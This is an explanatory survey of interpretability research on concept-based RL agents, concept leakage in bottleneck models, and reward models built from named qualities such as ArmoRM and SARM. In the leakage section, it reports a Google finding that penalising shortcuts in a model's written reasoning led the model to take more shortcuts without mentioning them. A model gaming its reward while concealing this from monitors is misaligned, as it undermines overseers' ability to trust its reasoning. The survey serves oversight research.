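Reading objects from memory is possible only in software that exposes them. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, trained a network to find the objects on the screen without labels. They also converted the policy into if-then rules instead of a tree. Comparing the combinations shows where the reward is lost:

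| Source of object positions | Policy | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | Neural network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Game memory | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned detector | Neural network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Learned detector | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| None, pixels only | Ordinary network | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Boxing, nearly all the loss comes from perception. With exact positions, the rules score within 2 points of the neural policy. Using the learned detector instead lowers the neural policy's score by 28 points, and rules based on the detected objects score another 13 points lower. In Pong, the detector lowers the score only slightly, and switching to rules lowers it by 2 to 4 points.

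These are the best configurations for fully interpretable agents, so they probably make the method look slightly better than it is. With the full list of concepts, the Pong rules scored only 4.8 even with exact positions, while the neural policy they came from scored 17.4. Removing irrelevant concepts fixed this in Pong but lowered the scores in Boxing.

Detection errors do not always reduce reward this much. In the SCoBots study, neural agents trained with 5 per cent of objects missing and a few pixels of random error in each position did noticeably worse only in Kangaroo. Grandien and colleagues' detector makes systematic errors rather than random ones. In Skiing, for example, it often mistook trees for the player, and the researchers did not train an agent for that game.

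### Concepts without names

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, used clusters of Go positions instead of hand-written concepts. He collected the 128 numbers that a trained agent's network calculates for each position and sorted the positions into 64 clusters of similar numbers. A new policy then chose its move using only the number of the position's cluster, such as 16 or 47.

On a 7 × 7 board, this policy won 99.1 per cent of its games against the program GnuGo and the original agent won 98.5 per cent, so the bottleneck doesn't appear to reduce the win rate. This result doesn't show that the clusters contain much information about the game, because GnuGo evidently loses to a fixed plan on this small board. Another agent in the study won 98 per cent of its games even though its network put every position into the same cluster, which gave its policy the same preferences whatever was on the board.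 A random player won only 3.5 per cent.

The clusters affected the agent's play. When Pravetz assigned positions to other clusters, the agent chose a different move in 69.4 per cent of 2,500 trials. Replacing the moves for cluster 16 with random ones reduced the win rate from 100 to 51.8 per cent, although the agent used it in only 15.4 per cent of positions. Cluster 47 was active in 33 per cent of positions, but randomising its moves lowered the win rate by only 9.4 points.

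These tests show which clusters matter but not what they mean. The cluster numbers are arbitrary, and rerunning the clustering from another random start groups many positions differently. A person would have to study the positions in cluster 16 and find a description that fits them before the policy became readable. Prism is therefore better described as a compressed policy than as one made from named concepts.

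In the Atari game Breakout, the original agent earned 15.1 points per life, while the same method's version with clusters earned 0.3, the same as random play. The clusters grouped similar-looking frames in which the ball was moving in different directions. These states need opposite actions, so merging them makes ε large. SCoBots avoid this problem in other games by including velocity or previous positions among the concepts.

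### Concepts in teams

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained teams of agents with policies that predict concepts, such as teammates' positions, and act on those predictions alone. The training objective adds the concept-prediction error to the usual reinforcement-learning objective, as in a joint bottleneck. He reports that these policies perform about as well as ordinary ones.

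One experiment used the concepts to test whether agents in a cooking game were cooperating, by replacing an agent's predictions about its teammate with a fixed value. The reward collapsed for a pair in which one agent filled the pot and the other delivered the soup, but it did not fall for a pair in which each agent cooked separately. Both pairs had learned to complete the task.

A similar test replaced an agent's predictions about itself. If the team's reward stayed the same, the agent was probably contributing nothing. Such tests need some care because a policy may also fail when given a combination of concepts that was absent from its training. Grupen examines this possibility.

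### Readable policies and opaque critics

Most of these agents have a readable policy, or at least readable inputs to it, but an ordinary network as their critic. SCoBots train with PPO, an algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together. Both are networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The researchers convert the policy into a tree but leave the critic as it is, so it still computes values from named inputs through unnamed hidden units. Yang's agent has a decision tree as its policy and an ordinary network as its critic.

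DRS chooses concepts using action values from a neural network, so it depends on an opaque value function even before the concept policy exists. Raman and colleagues show that if these values are wrong by at most δ, the chosen set's ε is at most 4δ above the best possible. In MiniGrid, the algorithm also worked well when the agent that supplied the values had trained for only 100,000 steps. DRS seems fairly robust to random error, but a systematic fault in the network's values could lead it to discard a concept that people care about.

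An opaque critic is less of a problem once training is over, because the finished agent no longer uses it, and anyone can read the tree to see how the agent will act. But the tree gives only an action for each situation, not how much reward the agent can expect from there. The Pong tree, for instance, showed that the agent followed the opponent's paddle, but not whether the critic's value estimates also depended on that paddle. If training continues, the critic will keep shaping the policy in ways that nobody can read.

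### Making the values readable

The most direct way to make the values readable is to use a weighted sum for them as well. *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (Yi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this for recommendations, learning from records of past user behaviour. Each step of a session has its own weights, and the features describe the user, the current item and the item to recommend next. The agent recommends the item with the highest estimated value, so the same weights explain both its values and its choices. The methods modify ordinary least squares to keep the weights from fitting noise, and they set the strength of this correction automatically.

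In records from the video app Kuaishou, a neural network earned more reward than the linear methods. In advertising records from the shopping site Taobao, the network earned only slightly more than the best linear method and took about a hundred times as long to train as a different linear method. The network also made the best decisions in a simulation where the true values came from a linear formula. Its advantage there can't have come from interactions that a weighted sum would miss, so part of the gap may reflect how the weights were fitted.

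The linear method was better at identifying how much each feature mattered. In a second simulation, where the true weight of every feature was known, its weights stayed close to the true ones at all six steps. SHAP, a common method for explaining a model after training, was applied to the neural network and produced 12 extreme weights that did not match the true ones. The test favoured a linear method because the simulated world was linear, but the result supports Rudin's warning that an explanation produced after training can misdescribe a model.

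The readable weights also helped simplify the model. On the Kuaishou data, user activity, type of music and type of upload had the most influence, and the reward rose from 0.599 with all 34 features to 0.649 with only the top five. On the Taobao data, it rose from 0.02 with 14 features to 0.045 with three. Picking the best of several list sizes tends to exaggerate such gains, but the extra features evidently did not help, and they made the lists harder to read.

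In small or structured tasks such as these and the taxi task of Kim, Jang and Han, an agent with a readable value function loses little reward or even earns more. But the experiments don't show how much reward an agent that learns from images would lose.

A critic can also be split by source of reward. If the reward at each step is a sum of named parts, the value of a policy is the sum of the values of those parts:

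$$r = \sum_k r_k \quad\Rightarrow\quad V_\pi(s) = \sum_k V_\pi^{(k)}(s)$$

The delivery robot's starting value of 6.2 is the sum of −1.9 for moving and 8.1 for the parcel. A separate network could estimate each part. A reader would then see the expected loss from moving and the expected gain from the parcel, but not how each network calculated them. The parts add up exactly, so splitting the value loses nothing in principle, but in practice each network adds its own errors, which could change the agent's choices.

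The parts sum to the total value only if they all describe the same policy. Suppose the robot can again enter the side room for 2 points and end its trip. If each network learned the best value its own part could reach, moving would be worth 0, because the robot could enter the side room at once. The parcel would be worth 8.1 and the side room 2, for a total of 10.1. But no trip can return more than 6.2, because the robot can't both stop at the side room and deliver the parcel.

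## Do concepts keep their meaning when they are trained for accuracy?

When Österlund tuned his chess engine Texel, one feature's weight came to reflect a trap that had no feature of its own, but the feature still recorded exactly what its definition said. A concept that a neural network predicts gets its meaning from training instead of a fixed definition. If training also rewards accurate final answers, the number labelled "bone spur" can start to carry other information that helps with the answer, which researchers call leakage. Leakage can leave a concept's measured accuracy unchanged, so a model may look readable even though much of the accuracy of its final answers comes from information that it doesn't display. Removing leakage usually makes those answers less accurate, and researchers disagree about whether to remove all of it.

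### How a graded concept makes room for extra information

A network usually predicts a concept as a graded value such as 0.83, which people read as "probably yes". They would read 0.91 the same way, but the part of the model that computes the answer can produce a different output for each value.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show the effect in a small artificial task. The model must predict two concepts from seven numbers, and the answer is yes if either concept is true. The last column below uses invented values to illustrate how a joint bottleneck could predict concept 1 when the weight λ on the concept loss is low.

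| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Answer | Yes-or-no value for concept 1 | Graded value for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | 0.05 |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | 0.45 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 0.83 |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 0.83 |

Concept 1's graded values are always correct when rounded at 0.5. But any value above 0.25 also means the answer is yes, so the model hardly needs concept 2. This helps when concept 2 is hard to detect, because concept 1 provides backup evidence.

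λ determines how strongly training penalizes this backup. Raising the value in the second row from 0.05 to 0.45 increases the usual concept loss from −ln 0.95 = 0.05 to −ln 0.55 = 0.60. With λ = 1, the change reduces the total loss only if it lowers the answer loss by more than 0.55. With λ = 0.01, that threshold falls to 0.0055.

Parisini's team trained a model with yes-or-no concepts and two joint models with graded ones. In the joint model with λ = 1, the values for concept 1 depended somewhat on concept 2 and the answer, although concept accuracy was practically the same as in the yes-or-no model. In the joint model with λ = 0.01, the values for concept 1 were distributed more like the answer than like the concept itself.

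Leakage can make a correct intervention harmful. Suppose someone notices that concept 1 is false in the second row and changes its value from 0.45 to 0. If the model has learned to treat any value below 0.25 as a no, it now gives the wrong answer. In the experiment, interventions steadily improved the yes-or-no model, but they worked less well the more a model leaked.

### Early evidence

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reused the knee x-rays from the original bottleneck experiments. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a model given that concept's true value. The ranges cover the ten choices of concept, and the errors are in grades of arthritis.

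| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

A model that used only the information in one concept could hardly do much better than a model given that concept's true value. Yet with the tenth concept alone, the joint model's error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 for a model given the true value. The joint model did as well with that single concept as the independent bottleneck did with all ten. Margeloiu and his co-workers used λ = 1, the same weight as in the original x-ray experiment, so even a fairly strong concept loss had not prevented leakage.

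The original finding that a bottleneck does not reduce accuracy on x-rays still holds, because Koh and his colleagues also found it with independent training, where the model's second part cannot learn to exploit leaked information.

Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels affected each concept. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird in both the joint and the independent model. This is weaker evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, such maps may not be suitable for bottleneck models.

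Mahinpei and colleagues found in the same year that graded concepts can carry information about other concepts and the answer. They also found that this leakage was weaker with yes-or-no concepts, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025). A yes-or-no value can't express degrees, but a network may still settle borderline cases in a way that depends on the answer, and the second part of the model can learn from that pattern. In 2022 Havasi and colleagues proposed models that turn every predicted concept into yes or no before computing the answer. In one version, the model predicts the concepts one after another, so each can depend on the earlier ones.

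### Two definitions of leakage

Later researchers defined leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Parisini and colleagues compare what a predicted concept ĉᵢ reveals about the answer y with what the true concept cᵢ reveals:

$$\text{task leakage}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i;y) - I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

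If the four cases in the table are equally common, the uncertainty H(y) about the answer is 0.81 bits. The true concept 1 removes 0.31 bits (38 per cent). The graded value removes all of it, so the leakage is the other 62 per cent.

Concepts can also leak information about each other. To measure this, Parisini's team scales the information that two concepts a and b share by their uncertainties:

$$S(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

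The leakage is how much higher S is for the two predicted concepts than for the two true ones, or zero if S is lower.

The true concepts in the example are independent, so S is zero for them. If the model predicts concept 2 in a way that mirrors how it predicts concept 1, each predicted concept has an entropy of 1.5 bits and they share 1 bit, which gives a leakage of 0.67. Both scores stay at zero when a predicted concept carries less information than the true one, because that indicates poor concept learning rather than leakage.

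With real data, nobody knows the exact probabilities, so Parisini's team uses a nearest-neighbour method. For each example, it finds the distance to the third-nearest example, measured on both quantities together, then counts how many examples lie within that distance on each quantity alone. If the counts are low, the two quantities are closely linked.

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as what the predicted concepts reveal about the answer to someone who already knows all the true concepts:

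$$I(y;\hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

One way to estimate leakage is to train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts, then take the difference in their average log loss. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly moved in the right direction, but some were negative, although true leakage cannot be. The estimates also depended on the choice of classifier.

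The two definitions can disagree completely. In the "concept 1 or concept 2" task, the true concepts determine the answer, so the second definition gives zero leakage for any graded values. For the lizards and salamanders that share the concepts "no fur" and "four legs", it gives 0.49 bits if slightly different values for "fur" tell them apart. The second definition measures only the information about the answer that a model passes on beyond what the listed concepts provide, while the scores of Parisini's team also detect when a model uses one named concept to convey another. Someone who wants to read or correct individual concepts needs to know about both kinds of leakage.

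### Equal accuracy, unequal meaning

Ordinary accuracy figures can miss severe leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two joint models on artificial images of coloured shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both predicted the concepts and the answers with 100 per cent accuracy. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model with λ = 0.1 still answered perfectly, but the accuracy of the model with λ = 0.01 fell to about 33 per cent.

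Across eight datasets, the correlation between task leakage and this kind of damage ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure of leakage between concepts, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The new scores are therefore useful for comparing models, but they don't predict the damage exactly.

Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a weighted sum for the second part when the answer was not a weighted sum of the concepts increased it in 7 of 9. Engineers choose a weighted sum for a readable value function because people can follow it. But if the value depends on interactions between concepts, training can encode those interactions in the concepts themselves, which then lose their meaning. Adding the interaction as a named term, as a chess programmer would, avoids this.

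### Was there ever a bottleneck?

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) consider leakage a flaw in the design itself. Ordinary training requires each number to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. In principle, the first decimal place could encode the concept and the later ones the rest of the image.

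One test used artificial images of a single object in a room. The concepts described the object's colour and size, and the model had to classify its shape as one of four. Colour and size give almost no information about shape, but a joint bottleneck classified the shape correctly in every image. Its concept values also removed 20.6 per cent of the uncertainty about the orientation, which was irrelevant to the answer. Some leakage therefore occurs even when training doesn't reward it, because nothing in training makes the network discard the information.

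Their remedy gives each concept a fixed target, 3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent, and penalises the squared distance between the network's number and the target. It also adds random noise to the numbers, which makes small differences between them useless. The table compares the percentage of correct answers for this method with the percentages for two models that compute the answer from yes-or-no concepts.

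| Model | Shapes | CIFAR-10 photographs | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100.0 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 91.6 |
| Joint bottleneck | 100.0 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 91.1 |
| Yes-or-no concepts, predicted in sequence | 29.7 | 68.9 | 75.5 | 89.9 |
| Yes-or-no concepts, predicted together | 29.7 | 62.3 | 73.5 | 91.8 |
| Weak penalty | 100.0 | 72.4 | 78.3 | 90.6 |
| Strong penalty | 30.1 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 88.7 |

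On shapes, eliminating leakage lowers accuracy by 70 percentage points, but the named concepts never justified that lost accuracy, since guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. On the photographs, yes-or-no concepts lower accuracy by 0 to 11.5 points compared with the joint bottleneck, and the strong penalty lowers it by 2.4 to 4.1 points.

The penalty is less effective than its results on shapes suggest. Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage as the share of uncertainty about unlisted attributes that the concept values removed, beyond what the true concepts reveal. The strong penalty lowered this share from 3.8 to 2.4 per cent for birds, but only from 18.5 to 17.6 per cent for CIFAR-10. The measure can also miss important leakage. With the weak penalty on shapes, the measured share fell from 18.1 to 2.5 per cent, but the model still named every shape correctly, so the concept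 values must still have contained information about the shape itself.

Independent training needs no extra penalty, and how much it reduces performance depends on the concept list. In Margeloiu's experiment, it raised the error on x-rays from 0.42 to 0.44. On birds, it lowered accuracy by about 4 points with all 112 concepts, and accuracy fell to 47.6 per cent with only 22.

A stronger concept loss is the simplest remedy. In experiments by Parisini's team, leakage fell as λ rose, but levelled off above zero. At λ = 10 or more, training could fail, and on one dataset only three of five runs reached 90 per cent accuracy.

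In models that represent each concept by a vector, training the concepts harder for accuracy moved some of the leakage out of the probabilities that users see and into the vectors that determine the answer, which then carried more information about other concepts. Google reported a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). A training run that accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning cut openly discussed shortcuts by 61 per cent but raised the share taken without mention from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

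### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a strict model loses accuracy, and he cites user studies in which people were unwilling to accept that loss in return for interpretability. A partly readable model that people use is better than a fully opaque network, if that is the realistic alternative.

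He also objects that critics call leaky models uninterpretable without saying what observation would disprove that claim. Researchers usually judge these models by how accurate their answers and concepts are and by how they respond to interventions. A leaky model can do well on all of these.

He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. For a model with a side channel Z, they are roughly

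$$I(Y;Z \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;\hat{C}_i \mid Z,\hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

The first condition requires the side channel to contain everything in the input X that is relevant to the answer Y but missing from the concepts C. The second requires each predicted concept to contribute as much to the answer as the true concept would, given all the other concepts (written with the subscript −i). Information about bone spurs should therefore be in the bone-spur number, where a doctor can change it, not in the side channel.

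His main evidence is the bird model with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed numbers, which identified 73.3 per cent of the birds and still responded well to interventions. With ordinary joint training alone, the same model hardly responded to them. The difference came from an extra training loss that penalised wrong answers given after every concept was set to its true value.

The extra loss even worked on a network with no concept loss. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 of the network's internal numbers with the true concept values and penalised wrong answers. The network learned to respond to interventions on those numbers, and the numbers also began to track the concepts when they were not overwritten. For a typical concept, a photograph that had it scored higher than one that lacked it about 81 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. He suggests that using the supplied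 concept is easier for a network than encoding the same information again elsewhere. If he is right, this would explain why the second condition seems to come about without direct training.

These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful interventions. They are weaker evidence that missing concepts make leakage necessary. When Parisini's team gave a classifier the true values of 22 bird concepts, apparently the same selection, it identified 83.6 per cent of the birds. Most of the strict model's errors therefore come from mispredicting these concepts rather than from missing concepts. Better detection of the same concepts might close much of the gap without leakage, although some of the species-wide labels may describe features that are not visible in a given photograph.

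Improvement after an intervention is also weaker evidence that a concept has kept its meaning than it seems. In a vector model, an intervention selects either the "black wings" or the "no black wings" vector, and the network computes both from the photograph. The network can put more useful information about the species into the vector it predicts is correct. Selecting the correct vector then improves the answer even if wing colour contributes little. Parisini's team found this pattern in two of five datasets, including the bird dataset. A side channel that stays fixed during interventions avoids this particular problem.

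### When only some concepts are corrected

A doctor will rarely check every concept, but Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss trains the model only for the case where all of them are correct. Four months after his paper, he co-authored *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which studies what happens when only some concepts are corrected. It proves that his two conditions do not guarantee safe interventions.

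Their proof uses a named concept c and an unlisted fact u, each either 0 or 1. Suppose the right answer is c + 10u, and the side channel z records only whether the predicted concept ĉ and u differ. The model works out u by comparing z with ĉ. Now let c = 1 and u = 0, and suppose the model wrongly predicts ĉ = 0:

| | Concept used | z | Inferred u | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
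| Before the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the intervention | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 1 |

The intervention sets the concept to its true value, but z still refers to the old prediction, so the model gets u wrong. If c and u are each 1 half the time and the concept is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, this intervention raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. The second condition still holds exactly, and z still contains 0.92 of the required 1 bit of information about u. Increasing the weight on u can make the harm arbitrarily large.

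The example proves that such harm is possible but not that it occurs in trained models, and the extra loss would penalise the model in the example. Verghese and colleagues therefore also tested bird models with side channels, using 80 lists of 50 concepts. They corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and recorded the average loss on the test photographs after each correction. In models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average loss slightly. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than before any correction.

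They added a penalty for each intervention that makes the answer worse. For a set S of corrected concepts and one further concept i, it is

$$\max\left(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\right)$$

where ℓ is the loss in the answer. Training samples such steps at random, since 50 concepts allow more than 10¹⁵ combinations. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4 per cent, and accuracy hardly changed, at 78.1 per cent compared with 78.2.

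The 91.2 per cent figure makes the problem sound larger than it was on average, because it counts even tiny increases in loss. The largest increases averaged 0.0054 before the new penalty and 0.0004 after it. These averages cover many photographs, however, so they could hide serious harm in a few. Harm also grew as the concept list became less complete, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage most useful.

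### What a reader can still do with a leaky value function

With benign leakage, interventions still mostly work if the model was trained for both partial and complete ones. Users can also still see roughly how much each named concept contributes. If the second part is a weighted sum and the side channel stays fixed, a concept's weight determines exactly how much the score changes when only that concept changes.

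Two situations can display identical concepts and receive different values, so a reader can no longer account for the whole score from what is displayed. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain its predictions either. Such a list may indeed fail to explain the right answer, which may depend on missing concepts. But when the second part receives only yes-or-no concepts, the displayed values fully determine the model's output, even when that output is wrong.

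Leakage also hides missing concepts. If a model without leakage cannot tell lizards from salamanders, it makes obvious errors, and the designer can add "scales" to the list. Leakage keeps accuracy high, so the designer has no reason to look for a missing concept. Parisini and his colleagues recommend training a classifier on the true concepts first, which reveals an incomplete list before leakage can hide it.

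Unnamed terms are most harmful to someone who wants to rule out unwanted goals. Suppose the delivery robot's value function had named terms for distance and the parcel, plus 500 unnamed numbers. An engineer could correct a wrong distance and see the value change sensibly, but could not tell from the named terms whether the function also gave 9 points to the side room. Tests on familiar situations would not settle this either, because leakage can badly weaken interventions when the data change, as Espinosa Zarlenga accepts.

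## Can a reward model for language models be a weighted sum of named qualities?

Companies train chatbots to earn high scores from a reward model, so an unwanted preference in that model can pass into the chatbot. Several research groups have tried to make the score easier to understand by computing it as a weighted sum of ratings for named qualities, such as honesty or clarity. On standard tests, the best of these models rank responses about as well as opaque reward models do. Their weights are harder to interpret than they look, because a model can give two qualities equal weight even though its score is much more sensitive to one of them.

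### How a reward model learns from pairs

To train a standard reward model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask a rater, who may be a person or another language model, which response is better. They then take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. Training adjusts the network until the gap between two scores predicts the rater's choice:

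$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, uses the difference between two responses' scores to predict which one a rater will pick. It has the same form as the Elo formula, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. If two responses score 1.2 and 0.2, the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that the rater picks the first. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater picks the first response and 1.31 if the rater picks the second.

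Adding 5 points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change the model's predictions about which response is preferred. A single score therefore has no meaning on its own, and pairwise training gives no basis for comparing scores across prompts.

A language model writes its response word by word but receives a reward only at the end, so the reward model is a value function only for finished responses. The value of a half-written response is the average score of the completions the language model might write, which a critic has to estimate separately. The score also measures only the rater's judgement of the text, not later results such as the money someone loses by following its investment advice.

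*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) gives the usual reason for learning from preference pairs. It would take a lot of work to specify every dimension of quality in advance and score each response on all of them, especially vague ones like helpfulness. Preference data instead reveal an overall notion of "goodness".

Even an ordinary reward model ends in a weighted sum, which Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes as

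$$r = w^{\top}h + b$$

Here h is the network's final list of internal numbers, which has 4,096 entries in the eight-billion-parameter models he studied. The form is already as simple as Shannon's chess formula, so the difficulty is finding named quantities to put into it.

### ArmoRM and weights that change with the prompt

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024) built ArmoRM, an early and influential example that predicts ratings on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They argued that pairwise labels discard information, since a pair rated 5 and 1 gets the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2. They therefore froze the body of an existing reward model and fitted a linear layer on top of it to absolute ratings from eight datasets.

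A fixed set of weights seemed too rigid to them. Safety should count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and for little when it asks for help with algebra. A second network therefore reads the prompt and produces 19 weights gᵢ, which are never negative and add up to 1. Most of the objectives also correlated strongly with verbosity, so the model subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each:

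$$R = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\big(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}\big)$$

Each λᵢ is set so that the adjusted rating has no rank correlation with verbosity across a large reference dataset. Multiplying out the formula shows that the verbosity rating gets an extra weight of −Σ gᵢλᵢ, which changes from prompt to prompt. The 19 weights a reader sees are all nonnegative and don't include this extra weight, so the reader has to calculate it to know how ArmoRM treats long answers.

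On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, ArmoRM reached 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the opaque model whose frozen layers it uses. Most of this improvement came from reasoning and a category of difficult chats, while accuracy on ordinary chats fell from 99.4 to 96.9. But ArmoRM also learned from extra ratings and ten preference datasets, so the result doesn't show that the named objectives themselves improved accuracy. A model with more than 40 times as many parameters, which also predicts separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, scored 89.3.

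The network that sets the weights has three hidden layers of 1,024 units. A reader can see that safety got a weight of 0.4 for a certain prompt but not why.

### Concept Bottleneck Reward Models

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, criticised ArmoRM for repeating some objectives under different definitions and for never testing whether its individual ratings were accurate. Their own design uses ten qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. One network estimates the list of qualities c from the prompt and response, another computes the weights w from the prompt alone, and the reward is

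$$r = w \cdot c = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_{10}c_{10}$$

Suppose a parent asks what dose of a painkiller is safe for a small child. Response A is brief and correct, and response B is friendly, long and partly wrong. The table uses invented numbers and sets the weights of the other five qualities to zero.

| Quality | Weight | Response A | Response B | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
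| Correctness | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +1.00 |
| Safety | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
| Helpfulness | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.20 |
| Readability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.20 |
| Verbosity | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.25 |
| Reward | | 3.75 | 2.45 | +1.30 |

The lead of 1.30 corresponds to a predicted 79 per cent chance that a rater would choose A, and the last column shows that correctness accounts for most of that lead. If the same ten numbers belonged to two responses about a film, the weights might be 0.5 for correctness, 1 for helpfulness, 1.5 for readability and 0 for the rest. Response B would then win by 2.35 to 1.80. Such a model therefore has no single weight for correctness, because its weights depend on the prompt, though not on the response.

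Laguna and colleagues did not compare their model with an opaque one, so their experiment does not measure how much performance is lost by making a model readable. GPT-4o judged which of two responses was better on each of the ten qualities, and the researchers calculated the overall preference as a linear combination of those judgements. A comparison using these preferences could hardly have given a realistic figure, because nothing outside the ten qualities could affect them, whereas real raters may care about other things.

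The experiment mainly tested a way to reduce the number of labels needed. The model selected 320 judgements at a time, choosing those predicted to be most informative. Its estimates of the qualities improved faster than with randomly chosen judgements, but its accuracy at predicting preferences was about the same. Checking a readable reward model only by its preferences can therefore miss differences in how accurately it estimates the named qualities. Training on quality judgements and preferences together also leaves room for leakage, as the researchers acknowledge.

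### SARM and features named after training

Listing and labelling qualities is expensive, so in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) let a network find its own features and named them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal numbers from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. The larger version of SARM, their reward model, has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active for any response.

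The researchers trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using the last token of each sentence in 50 million stretches of web text. They then discarded the upper half of the language model and put a weighted sum on top of the features:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i. The weights and the lower half of the language model were trained on pairs in the ordinary way, while the autoencoder was kept fixed. Finally, GPT-4o read passages that activate a feature and described what they have in common.

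RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, mostly tests whether a reward model scores one correct response above three wrong ones. Its "ties" category tests whether equally good answers get similar scores. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' figures, and the overall score is the average of the six category scores.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Overall | Factuality | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
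| SARM-4B | 4.3 | 73.6 | 68.5 | 91.3 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | not public | 72.3 | 82.9 | 87.3 | 85.4 |
| Skywork 8B, opaque | 7.5 | 71.8 | 69.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7.5 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 82.2 | 66.3 |
| SARM-3B | 2.7 | 64.2 | 58.6 | 87.3 | 55.6 |
| SARM-2B | 2.0 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 84.9 | 56.0 |

SARM-4B beat the opaque Skywork model, whose developers had published the preference pairs SARM learned from. More than two thirds of its lead came from the ties category, and Skywork did better on factuality and safety. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with an untrained layer of the same size and repeated the training, the score fell from 73.6 to 68.4, so the sparse features evidently helped. The two smaller versions scored far lower, but the comparison included no opaque models of their size, so we can't tell how much of that is due to the features.

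The names deserve more caution than the scores. Feature 60427, "ethical considerations", has a positive weight, but one of the passages that activate it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The model may therefore be partly rewarding a polite closing line as well as ethical reflection. The same sentence about reusable code activates both feature 58353, which is supposed to detect calculations and programming, and feature 5500, which is supposed to detect general advice. Zhang and colleagues say that their training method doesn't guarantee features that match human concepts. Even with perfect names, a score made of up to 192 active features would be hard to understand.

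Changing the weights gives direct control over the scores. When the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature, scores rose for good responses to safety prompts and hardly changed elsewhere. A weighted sum guarantees that a response without the feature keeps its score, but the experiment adds evidence that the feature was active mainly where its name suggests.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models on only 1,000 examples each. Their own model, which uses 256 directions from a sparse autoencoder, was the most accurate on truthfulness and beat most of the others on two safety datasets. But it combines the directions with a small neural network, so no direction has a single weight.

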